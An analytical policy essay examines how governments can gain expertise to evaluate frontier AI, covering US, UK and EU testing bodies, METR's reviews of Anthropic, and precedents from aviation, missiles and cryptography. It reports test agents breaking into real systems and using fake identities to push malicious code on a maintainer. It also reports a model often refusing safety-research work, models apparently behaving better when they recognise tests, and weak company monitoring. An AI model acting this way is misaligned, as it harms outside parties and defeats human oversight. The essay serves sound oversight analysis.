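By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing. In November Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported that the centre gets $10 million a year and has no permanent leader (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. Two former officials told Burke anonymously that the centre's staff had recently been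 asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think working closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Burke gives no example of an altered finding, but outsiders would struggle to detect one while the centre publishes nothing.

Private ownership of AI did not cause most of this. A laboratory that owned every model in the country could also lose two directors in a year and stop publishing. The small budget is a separate problem. At the Software Engineering Institute's average of roughly $186,000 per employee, $10 million would support about 54 people. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give more money to the centre, which tests OpenAI's models. The request isn't good evidence of capture, because customers have more reason to trust a clean result from a well-funded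 tester.

Part of the centre's testing expertise comes from another private company. Scale AI, which builds tests of AI systems for companies and governments, announced a joint research agreement with the centre in February 2025. The first product is DualChem, a set of 600 realistic chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm (Alder, 2026, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). The government chose the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks, and Scale contributed its knowledge of how to build the test.

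Scale then tested roughly 30 frontier models on DualChem. They were generally about 50 per cent accurate, and the best reached about 67 per cent. Models usually answered a question even when they identified it as potentially dangerous, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

The government gained a useful test, and developers can't train their models to pass it because the questions are not public. But Scale still has most of the skill needed to make the next one. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, offered to repeat the exercise in any field officials care about, which would give them "a true governmentwide testing capacity". In practice, much of that capacity would belong to Scale. Scale is also not a disinterested supplier, because Meta, which makes frontier models, bought 49 per cent of it in 2025.

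### Executive Order 14409 and the September pact

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), offers the government another route to unreleased models. Under the order, several agencies must develop classified tests of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed it and so count as "covered frontier models".

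A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The two sides jointly choose these partners, which are meant to include companies that run critical infrastructure.

All of this is voluntary, and the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a licensing requirement. The agencies were to design the framework with the developers, so the companies being examined helped set the terms. Access is also subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.

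The timing favours developers because the 30-day period ends when a model is released to partners, regardless of when the company's own staff began using it. So a company could run a model internally for months before officials heard of it. The framework also excludes models with modest hacking skills, even those with extensive knowledge of biology.

The Congressional Research Service says the review may be too short to find the risks. It also says participating companies may face more probing questions about their models' design, their training data and the results of their own attacks on their safeguards. The government would learn much more from good answers than from a month with a finished model, but the order does not require companies to give them.

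The classified tests give the state its own advantage, because developers can't train models to pass tests they have never seen and the NSA knows a great deal about hacking that no company does. But secrecy also makes the results harder to trust and leaves companies that want early access unsure how to qualify. In the Federation of American Scientists paper that objects to the NSA's double role, Liu also complains that nobody has published criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Liu wants NIST to write them.

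US officials had settled the details of voluntary AI safety tests by 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reported that a White House official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report results. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The public has no way to tell whether the NSA has learned much since then.

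Later that month, after more reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not said how it will monitor the companies. Without monitoring, the government gets promises from them but no new knowledge, and they have plenty of room to act unobserved.

Still, companies may feel less free to refuse than these texts suggest, because a developer that expects government orders or disputes has a reason to volunteer. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and the Pentagon has had its own dispute with the company.

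### What British testers found for themselves

UK AISI also depends on voluntary agreements, but it has told the public far more. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISSI's. In its first few months it recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford along with 23 other researchers, and by May 2024 its technical team had more than 30 people. Lockwood predicted that a government would fail to attract and keep leading experts. UK AISI's hiring counts against the prediction about attracting them, at least for testing models.

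The institute has partnerships with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and each company decides what to share. Some have provided models before release, or versions with certain safety filters switched off. In July 2026 the institute also published early lessons from attacking the systems that frontier companies use to monitor their own AI. A tester could not learn about these safeguards from a model's weights.

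In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models working as coding assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research, behaviour that a developer might prefer not to find. One of the models was a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had not yet released. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, but the snapshot often refused to help with safety research.

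In July 2026 the institute discovered, partly by accident, that an AI agent had turned to real targets during a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the exercise, which staff ran 122 times on simulated networks with seven models. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its machines. Staff investigated and found that the agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had tried to get malicious code into a public software project and had used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it.

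The maintainer refused, and the institute shut the tests down within about an hour of the alert. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of them, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They found no evidence of real-world harm.

The institute's staff discovered the misconduct on computers they controlled, in records they could read in full, so no company had to report it to them. They could also publish an account that embarrassed a developer they rely on for access. A public body that owns no frontier model could hardly have hoped for a better result.

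The incident also embarrassed the institute, whose own mistakes had helped cause it. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not reconsidered that decision quickly enough as models improved. It had also set up some runs incorrectly, so that the task appeared impossible to finish by the intended route. Nobody was watching the runs live, and the misconduct had gone on for three days before the alert. Developers know their own models better, but Anthropic and OpenAI had similar trouble and disclosed breaches that summer. Still, a public laboratory that tests dangerous models has to be good at containing them as well as judging them, which costs money.

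The institute could then investigate further without waiting for the developer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, its October follow-up, describes how it replayed the scenario with changes. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, uninvolved person did not make it attack less often, although its answers often described such an attack as harmful when testers asked about it separately. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested, so some of the apparent improvement may come from models recognising a test.

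The incident is now also used to compare companies. In September the institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A developer can run such a test on its own models but has no right to see its rivals' unreleased ones.

These results still depend on the developers' permission. Anthropic or OpenAI could decline to supply the next unreleased model, or supply it too late for thorough testing. The institute's experiments also show how a model behaves, but not what in its training caused that behavior. Finding the cause would require training records that the developer holds.

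### The European Commission's right to look

The European Union now relies on law rather than companies' permission for access. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

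Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission first asks an AI company for documents and information. If these are not enough to establish whether the company is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a risk on a European scale, it can require access to the model itself, either through the kind of interface customers use or through deeper technical means, including source code. The Commission can appoint independent experts to examine the model, and it can fine a company that refuses them access.

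The Commission sets the terms, and a company can't withhold an answer simply because it is a trade secret, though the Commission must keep it confidential. No American or British tester has a comparable right over a private company's model.

The Act's main limit is that it generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems during testing, and some lawyers argue that this exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the Commission can examine a model that Europeans already use but not the one a company is developing to replace it. Bills before the US Congress that would place government evaluators inside AI companies are partly an attempt to avoid this problem.

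It is too early to say what the Commission has learned. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly within the month. How much it learns from them will depend on its staff's expertise. A right to see source code is little use to an official who can't tell whether the code matches the company's description of it, and the Commission has to hire from the same small pool of experts as everyone else.

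### The Genesis Mission and Venado

In dollar terms, the Department of Energy has obtained much more from AI companies than the testing bodies have. Its Genesis Mission aims to use AI to double the country's scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). In October 2026 eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the mission's consortium. Nvidia pledged the most, at $1 billion, followed by AMD with $500 million and OpenAI with $200 million (Wilkinson 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*).

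The headline figure probably overstates the companies' generosity, because a credit usually costs its issuer less than its face value. It is also a poor measure of access to knowledge. Nearly two-thirds of the total comes from the two chip makers, and credits pay for time on a machine or a model without entitling a laboratory to know how the developer trained the model.

The government largely decides which scientific problems to work on, but the companies decide which tools to supply. The department also involved companies in the programme by requiring large teams applying to its $293 million research call to include a private partner. Companies took part in more of the first 278 awards than universities, national laboratories or non-profits did.

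OpenAI's model weights sit on a government machine, the Los Alamos supercomputer Venado. OpenAI announced the plan in January 2025 as part of the wider partnership with the national laboratories that GZERO Media described. Scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia were to share the models for national security work. With the models on site, the laboratories can apply them to secrets they could never send to a company's servers. It is also harder for OpenAI to cut off the laboratories' access suddenly.

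In principle, Los Alamos could also study the calculations inside these models, as anyone can with downloaded weights. Whether OpenAI allows this depends on a contract that the public has not seen. The announced purpose was to help scientists with their own research, and it did not suggest that Los Alamos would examine the models on the public's behalf.

The difference between using a model and understanding it would become clear if a laboratory's supplier withdrew. A laboratory with credits would lose its tools. Los Alamos could perhaps keep running an old OpenAI model for a while, though newer models would soon overtake it. Neither laboratory would know how to build a replacement or could tell whether the company's next model was safe.

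That test is a little too strict, because people do learn from using a model. A weapons physicist who works with one every day will notice errors that an ordinary evaluator would miss, and can warn officials not to rely on it for certain calculations. The nuclear-content classifier grew out of such expertise. But the physicist learns only where the model fails in one field. Daily use is unlikely to reveal whether the model would behave differently without supervision, or what its developer is training now.

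The Genesis Mission gives laboratories a great deal of use of the companies' AI tools and some understanding of how AI performs in science. It does little to help the government judge the companies, and could make that harder, because a laboratory whose research depends on donated tools has a reason not to criticise the donor.

### What METR could establish from the inside

Governments have rarely had unrestricted access to a company's internal records, so the best evidence on what deeper access would give them comes from METR, a non-profit evaluation group. METR examined Anthropic under several sets of terms during 2026.

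In an initial pilot between mid-February and mid-March, METR assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. The four competitors had agreed to give the same outside organization access, but any of them could refuse next time.

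METR also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The February report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. Anthropic gave METR some unpublished material for the review. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. METR was criticizing the argument, which a careful reader can do without being able to prove the conclusion false.

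The review published on 20 October is the clearest example of how extensive such reading can be. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

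The part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that was examined makes an argument from eight claims. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Others are that the expected harm from known faults is low, and that severe unknown faults are unlikely or would probably be caught in time. Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was low as of July 2026.

Jurkovic and colleagues guessed that this was right, but they gave more weight to the limits of what the models could do than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A safety case that rests on the models' limits becomes less convincing as models improve.

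The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who had read only the public version would have had too much confidence in that monitoring.

The reviewers could not check the report against anything else. If Anthropic's staff had misread a test or overlooked a failure, the reviewers would have repeated the mistake without noticing. Seeing a company's conclusions is therefore much less useful than seeing its evidence, even when the company behaves well.

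METR had closer access to the evidence in a separate project on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from August to October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

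METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Anthropic's own index of model capabilities gave 1.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, or other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR would not have noticed this discrepancy from inside one company, which is a good argument for a public body with access to several.

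The same access led METR to disagree with Anthropic about whether the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe had been low in mid-July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold itself and had updated it since its previous risk report.

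The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate reason, and METR could still state its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. But readers now have to rely on METR's judgment of the redacted evidence, where they previously had to rely on Anthropic's.

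A public laboratory would have an advantage here because its staff could show commercial secrets to cleared officials without revealing them to a competitor, as nuclear laboratories show weapons data to members of Congress. The people who have to decide could then see the evidence, even if the public could not.

Anthropic has since offered METR better terms. In mid-October it announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors, as well as company hardware and desks. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. No government tester is known to have a similar arrangement. Anthropic can presumably withdraw the access it granted.

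Even full access would leave some questions about risk unanswered. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people discuss auditing AI companies as if the science were more developed than it is. A financial auditor checks accounts that follow a standard form, whereas AI companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that someone could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a model may score well on a company's tests only because training taught it to pass them. In METR's study of Anthropic's research, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were as uncertain as METR's about how to put it together.

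## Precedents in which the state built expertise beside private industry

Governments have been testing frontier AI for only about three years, which is too short a time to tell whether a public body can keep its skills while the industry grows. There are longer records from aviation, ballistic missiles and cryptography, where the US government had to build or keep expertise while private firms and researchers were building their own.

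Someone who can choose which features to compare can use a precedent to support almost any proposal. Asking the same five questions of each case is fairer.

1. Who held the expertise at the start?
2. How fast did the technology move?
3. Did the public body have a legal right to see inside firms?
4. Did it have facilities or knowledge that firms lacked?
5. Was it independent of the firms?

Keeping a lead is easier than catching up, and both are harder when skills go out of date quickly. A public body may not need a legal right to inspect firms if it has something they badly want to use. Its independence affects whether anyone should believe what it reports.

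| | Aviation | Missiles | Cryptography | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise at the start | Thin everywhere | Thin everywhere | Almost all with the state | Mostly with a few companies |
| Speed | Years | Years | Decades for one standard | Months |
| Legal right to see inside firms | Not needed for the best-known work | Through contracts | No, but controls on exports and patents | Only in the EU, and mainly for models on the market |
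| Special facilities or knowledge | The largest wind tunnel in the world | A view of the whole missile | Secret methods of attack | Classified data and tests |
| Independence | Industry helped choose the questions | Doubtful until 1960 | From firms, but not from the spy agency | Limited where companies can withdraw access |

### Wind tunnels for private aircraft makers

Congress set up the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) in 1915 to study the problems of flight "with a view to their practical solution". NACA left aircraft manufacturing to private companies and ran laboratories until NASA took them over in 1958. Hansen's *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling* describes how the cowling, one of NACA's most famous results, began with a question from outside the agency.

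Many aircraft of the 1920s had radial engines, whose cylinders stand in a circle like the spokes of a wheel. The cylinders stuck out into the passing air, which cooled them but also slowed the aircraft. A metal cover, or cowling, would reduce this drag, but most designers assumed that covering the cylinders completely would overheat the engine. In May 1926, at the NACA's first conference for manufacturers, an unidentified attendee asked how far a cowling could extend over the cylinders without spoiling the cooling, and several others said they wanted to know too.

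The NACA would soon be able to find out, because its new Propeller Research Tunnel could hold a full-sized propeller. It was the largest wind tunnel in the world, 20 feet across at the throat. Local power stations could not supply enough electricity to run it, so the NACA got two surplus submarine engines from the navy.

Fred Weick, the engineer in charge, planned tests of ten arrangements, from a bare engine to complete enclosure, and the military and interested manufacturers approved the plan. Weick's team then changed one feature at a time and measured the effect. Engineers have long used this method on problems they do not fully understand, because with it they can find out what works before anyone knows why. At first, some cylinders got much too hot under the complete cowling. The team reshaped the openings and added plates to guide the air until the engine ran about as cool as a bare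 one. The complete cowling then reduced drag 2.6 times as much as the best conventional cowling.

The NACA published the result in November 1928. It told the press that manufacturers could fit the cowling for about $25 an aircraft and that the industry might save more than $5 million a year, which was more than Congress had given the NACA since its founding. The cowling raised the speed of a Curtiss Hawk, borrowed from the army, from 118 to 137 miles an hour.

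Hansen thinks journalists and the NACA's publicists made too much of this. Crude cowlings already existed, and a British government laboratory had developed a rival design, the Townend ring, at about the same time. Engineers also had to fit each cowling to its aircraft. When the NACA put cowlings on a three-engined Fokker, the engine in the nose performed about as well as expected, but the two under the wings showed no improvement. Weick's team then tested 21 positions for a wing engine and found that the best was directly in line with the wing. The NACA sent this finding confidentially to the army, the navy and American manufacturers, which helped give them a lead of several months over European firms. After 1932 nearly all American transport aircraft and bombers had their engines in roughly that position.

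The NACA succeeded without owning the aircraft industry's knowledge. Manufacturers knew more about building aircraft, but the NACA could take measurements that manufacturers could not, and these helped them sell better products. The NACA did not need the power to inspect companies for its cowling programme, because the companies raised the question themselves and the armed services lent the aircraft.

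The NACA could be so helpful to the industry partly because it rarely had to do anything the industry disliked. Frank Tichenor, who edited the magazine *Aero Digest*, complained in 1930 and 1931 that the NACA was spending money meant for science on mere development. Edward Warner, who edited a rival magazine and sat on two of the NACA's committees, assured its director of research that about 98 per cent of the comments he had heard on the attack were unfavourable. This is decent evidence that the industry liked the NACA's work, but not much evidence about whether the NACA could have published a finding that the industry hated.

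### What a wind tunnel for AI would be

Companies already own the largest computers, so a public laboratory would need a facility that is scarce for a reason other than its size.

The best candidate is probably a secure test range where a laboratory could run models from rival companies under identical conditions. It would have isolated networks, so that an AI agent could attack a simulated power company without reaching a real one, and classified tests that no developer had seen. No company can easily offer this to its competitors, who would not trust it with unreleased models. Companies might also want to use the range because even the best-equipped developers have lacked good containment. Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute all had agents reach real targets during tests in 2026.

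Weick's method could carry over as well. A laboratory could train a downloadable model many times, changing one ingredient of the training data each time, and see which changes make the model more likely to deceive its users. It could do this without a theory of how deception arises. But a result from one design can fail on another, as the NACA discovered when it tested the wing engines on the Fokker itself. A public AI laboratory would similarly have to test its findings on a frontier model, if it could get access to one.

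The comparison is weakest on incentives. Aircraft makers wanted to know about drag because reducing it improved their aircraft. An AI developer has similar reasons to welcome research on containment or on preventing theft of its weights, but much less reason to welcome a test that might delay a release. Speed is also a problem, because the question about cowlings took two and a half years to produce a published answer, and an AI developer would replace its best model several times in that period.

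### A private firm directs the missile programme

The NACA had time to build its own staff. In 1954 the Air Force urgently wanted an intercontinental ballistic missile, but neither the Air Force nor the aircraft industry had enough people who could manage the whole project.

The Air Force had relied on Boeing to integrate the B-52 bomber, with a project office to monitor the work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Nonprofits’* reports that for missiles the Air Force turned instead to a new private firm, Ramo-Wooldridge. The firm was to provide "systems engineering and technical direction", which meant working out how the engines, guidance and other parts fitted together and supervising the companies that made them. Simon Ramo, one of its founders, told NASA (1999) that officials had asked the firm to drop all its other plans and help assess the Soviet missile threat. It quickly recruited scientists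 and engineers from universities, industry and research laboratories, and later helped direct the Atlas, Thor, Titan and Minuteman missiles.

The Air Force got its experts quickly this way, but they worked for a company with commercial ambitions. Ramo-Wooldridge helped judge the work of firms it might later compete with. It could have steered a contract towards itself, or used what it learned from a rival's designs. Its 1958 merger with Thompson Products, a maker of aircraft and car parts, made these risks harder to dismiss.

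The Air Force had dealt with this kind of problem before. After World War II it placed Project RAND, a team of civilian scientists studying intercontinental warfare, inside the Douglas Aircraft Company. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *High Tech Trailblazers* recounts that RAND's potential influence raised concerns about conflicts of interest, and that in 1948 the Air Force arranged for the staff to move to a new non-profit corporation, a move Douglas did not oppose.

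In 1960 it did much the same with missiles. A new non-profit, the Aerospace Corporation, took over technical direction for most of the Air Force's missile and space work. By the end of the year, according to Astronautics Now, it had hired more than 1,700 people, a third of them scientists and engineers. Many of the specialists came from Space Technology Laboratories, the part of Ramo-Wooldridge that had done the missile work, and Aerospace also bought that company's newly finished research centre. Aerospace is now an FFRDC, the legal form the Federation of American Scientists proposes for an AI laboratory.

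The transfer is encouraging because so much of the expertise was tacit. The Air Force changed who employed the people who held the knowledge, so it did not have to extract it from them, and many of them could continue working together. A government that wanted an AI laboratory could likewise try to recruit an intact testing team, which might work better than hiring people one at a time.

By the early 1960s contractors had learned to do most of the detailed engineering themselves, so the Aerospace Corporation usually confined itself to overall design and supervision. A public body can therefore remain useful after firms overtake it in much of the detail, as long as someone still needs a view of the whole system.

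The Air Force had far more power over missile makers than any government has over AI companies. According to the Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), military sales made up 99.2 per cent of the Martin Company's business in 1958 and 5 per cent of General Motors'. Martin, which built the Titan missile, could hardly refuse to open its records to engineers sent by its only large customer. AI companies have hundreds of millions of customers besides the government, so in this respect they are much closer to General Motors.

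### The Bell Report and the sophisticated buyer

The Bureau's report is usually called the Bell Report after David Bell, the budget director. President Kennedy had asked Bell in July 1961 to review the government's use of contractors for research, including its effect on the government's own abilities. Federal spending on research and development had grown from about $100 million a year in the late 1930s to more than $10 billion, and institutions outside the federal government did about 80 per cent of the work.

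Bell and his colleagues did not object to this in principle, and they recommended that the government continue to rely heavily on contractors, but they worried about who would be left to manage those contractors. An official who can't evaluate technical advice has little choice but to follow it, so the adviser ends up making the decision. They admitted in their report that the Defense Department in particular had come "dangerously close" to letting contractors' employees do the work of senior officials.

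Nobody had chosen this outcome. The report explains that an agency can have a good reason for every contract it signs and still eventually lack the people to run its own programmes. Pay made the shortage worse, because many officials who ran large research programmes earned substantially less than people at the universities and companies doing subordinate parts of the work, and the best government scientists were leaving for contractors.

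The remedy was to make the government a "sophisticated buyer", one that knows what it wants and how to get it. To do this, Bell's group wanted the government to raise pay, give its laboratories challenging work and give their directors more freedom. Scientists would not stay to supervise other people's research if they had none of their own. This is another reason for a public AI laboratory to train some small models itself.

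According to the report, officials who lack good technical criteria also tend to check instead whether a contractor has followed administrative and financial procedures. Officials could easily make this mistake with AI, because someone who can't tell a good safety evaluation from a bad one can still confirm that the company submitted it on time and in the right format.

It is hard to tell how much good the report did. Kennedy approved it, and a subcommittee of the Defense Science Board largely agreed that year with its findings on government laboratories. GAO's *Need for Improved Guidelines in Contracting for Research With Government-Sponsored Nonprofit Contractors* (1969) found that the share of research administered outside the government was still about 80 per cent, but Bell had not tried to reduce that share. A better measure would be whether officials had become better judges of the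 work, which the spending figures don't show.

The report's most awkward implication for AI is that an FFRDC can't supply the government's ability to supervise contractors, because it is itself a contractor. According to the report, regulation and technical work closely tied to choosing a contractor would probably need the government's own staff. If Commerce set up a national AI laboratory and let CAISI shrink, the department would get better advice but have fewer staff able to judge whether to follow it.

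### The Data Encryption Standard

The state started far ahead of private industry in cryptography. Until the 1970s the NSA, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, controlled most of what Americans knew about it. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes a small commercial market, with the most advanced techniques classified and used mainly by soldiers, diplomats and spies.

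The National Bureau of Standards, which Congress later renamed NIST, began looking in 1972 for an encryption method to protect ordinary government and commercial data. It asked the public for designs in 1973 but received none that met its criteria. IBM submitted a design after a second request in 1974. The Bureau had few experts of its own, so it asked the NSA to evaluate the candidates. A revised version of IBM's design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

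DES scrambles data using a secret key, a string of 56 ones and zeros. The method can be public because security depends only on the key. An attacker with no faster method can try all 2⁵⁶ keys, about 72 quadrillion, and will on average find the right one after trying half. Each extra digit doubles the work, so the 128-digit key in IBM's original design would have made this attack 2⁷² times harder.

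The shorter key and changes to the S-boxes, the part of the design that substitutes one group of digits for another, made critics wonder whether the NSA had inserted a hidden weakness that only it could exploit. IBM would not publish all its reasons for the design, saying the NSA had asked it to keep some of them secret.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) that the NSA had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough and had helped indirectly with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design. Later research supports the committee on the S-boxes. The changes strengthened DES against a method of attack that hardly anyone outside secret research knew about at the time. Richard George, a member of one of the NSA's evaluation teams, told Route Fifty (*NSA reveals its secret*, 2011) that the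 agency had wanted the standard to be "as good as advertised".

The critics were right that the DES key was too short. At a workshop in 1976, one scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try every key within a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, and its partners built a machine for about $130,000 that found a key in 56 hours. George said the evaluators had not planned for a longer key because they had not expected DES to last as long as it did.

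The NSA therefore knew more than its critics, but only some of its advice was good, and for years outsiders could not tell which. Officials today are in much the same position when a company withholds the reasons for its safety decisions.

The government also helped to end the NSA's monopoly by publishing DES. Academics finally had a serious design to attack, and according to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a generation of codebreakers learned cryptanalysis by working on it.

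### Public-key cryptography

DES requires both parties to have the same secret key, so they first need a safe way to share it. Two other outsiders, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University, published a way around this in 1976. Their approach, public-key cryptography, gives each person two mathematically related keys, one published and one kept secret. Strangers can use the published key to send messages that only the holder of the secret key can read. British government cryptographers had found the idea a few years earlier, but their agency kept it secret until 1997, so the agency had little influence on how the world used it.

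The NSA had no equivalent of Restricted Data and relied on weaker tools. In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers suggesting that some of its members' discussions and publications might break export rules. The Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. Hellman's group consulted Stanford's lawyers and went ahead with a conference presentation. The NSA also had a secrecy order placed on a patent application by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin, but the government later lifted the order.

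Funding gave the NSA another possible way to control cryptography research. In 1980 Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the best-known public-key system, asked the National Science Foundation for a grant. The NSA offered to take over funding for all unclassified research in the field, which would have let it review every proposal for secrets. The White House decided that both agencies should continue to fund research.

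A voluntary scheme worked better. From 1980, researchers could send papers to the NSA before publication. The National Research Council found that the agency had asked for only a few changes by 1996, apparently without discouraging research for long. The scheme let the NSA see some work early, in return for letting nearly all of it be published.

### The Clipper chip

For a while the NSA still tried to lead by keeping its designs secret. In the mid-1980s it announced that it would stop endorsing DES products after 1988 and promote classified hardware incompatible with them. Banks had invested heavily in DES and worried about the cost of replacing it. Partly because of this dispute, Congress passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made NIST responsible for standards to protect unclassified government data. NIST still depended on the NSA for much of its technical advice.

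In 1992 AT&T announced an encrypted telephone that used DES. The government feared that a mass market in such devices would defeat lawful wiretaps, and in April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip. The chip used a secret NSA encryption method called Skipjack, with an 80-bit key. The government would place a copy of each chip's key in escrow, and officials with a court order could use the copy to decrypt calls.

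Almost everyone who sent NIST written comments opposed the plan, but NIST adopted it in February 1994. To reassure people about Skipjack, the government let five outside experts examine it, and they found no significant risk of a shortcut for breaking it. Smid (2021) recalls in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* that their report changed few minds. Later in 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the escrow system itself. Companies also doubted that foreign customers would buy products to which the US government held the keys. The government had virtually abandoned the scheme by 2001.

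The government published Skipjack in 1998, and it turned out to be a strong encryption method for its time. The five experts had been right, but other cryptographers had not been able to check their work and disliked what the chip was for. An independent review of a secret AI model could fail to persuade people for the same reasons, even if the reviewers were honest and had seen everything they needed.

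### An open competition for a new standard

By 1997 NIST needed a successor to DES and had a damaged reputation. Smid, who led the project, writes that NIST's cryptography group was small and that some people questioned whether NIST should set encryption standards. Expertise outside the government had grown enormously, so NIST decided to use it.

NIST checked that the NSA had no objection, then invited anyone in the world to submit a design for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Entrants had to publish their methods and agree to let everyone use the winning design without paying royalties. Designs had to support keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, because NIST did not want another argument about key length. The agency had no money for outside research and could offer the winner only the honour of being chosen.

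NIST received 21 designs for the Advanced Encryption Standard and accepted 15 in August 1998. Cryptographers around the world, including rival entrants with an incentive to find flaws, then tried to break them. NIST narrowed the field to five a year later, and in October 2000 it chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen (Jackson, 2000, *NIST selects algorithm for a new Advanced Encryption Standard*). NIST also published the NSA's simulations of how fast the finalists would run in hardware.

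This was a sharp change for a government that had recently promoted an encryption chip with a secret design. It no longer claimed to have the best designers. NIST set the requirements, organised attacks on the candidates and made the final choice, which took far fewer experts than inventing the best method in secret would have. Smid is describing his own project, but AES has since become one of the most widely used encryption standards in the world.

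An AI testing body could, for example, hold a similar open competition for the best way to detect sabotage by an AI agent, with each team trying to defeat the others' entries. Companies would not have to reveal their models to take part. But testing a frontier model itself is different, because AES entrants had to publish everything about their designs and AI companies publish much less.

DES also suggests how to stop developers from training their models to pass a test. Its encryption method was public and only the key was secret. A laboratory could similarly publish how it writes and scores its questions, so that outsiders could find faults, but keep the questions secret.

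### When NIST relied on the NSA again

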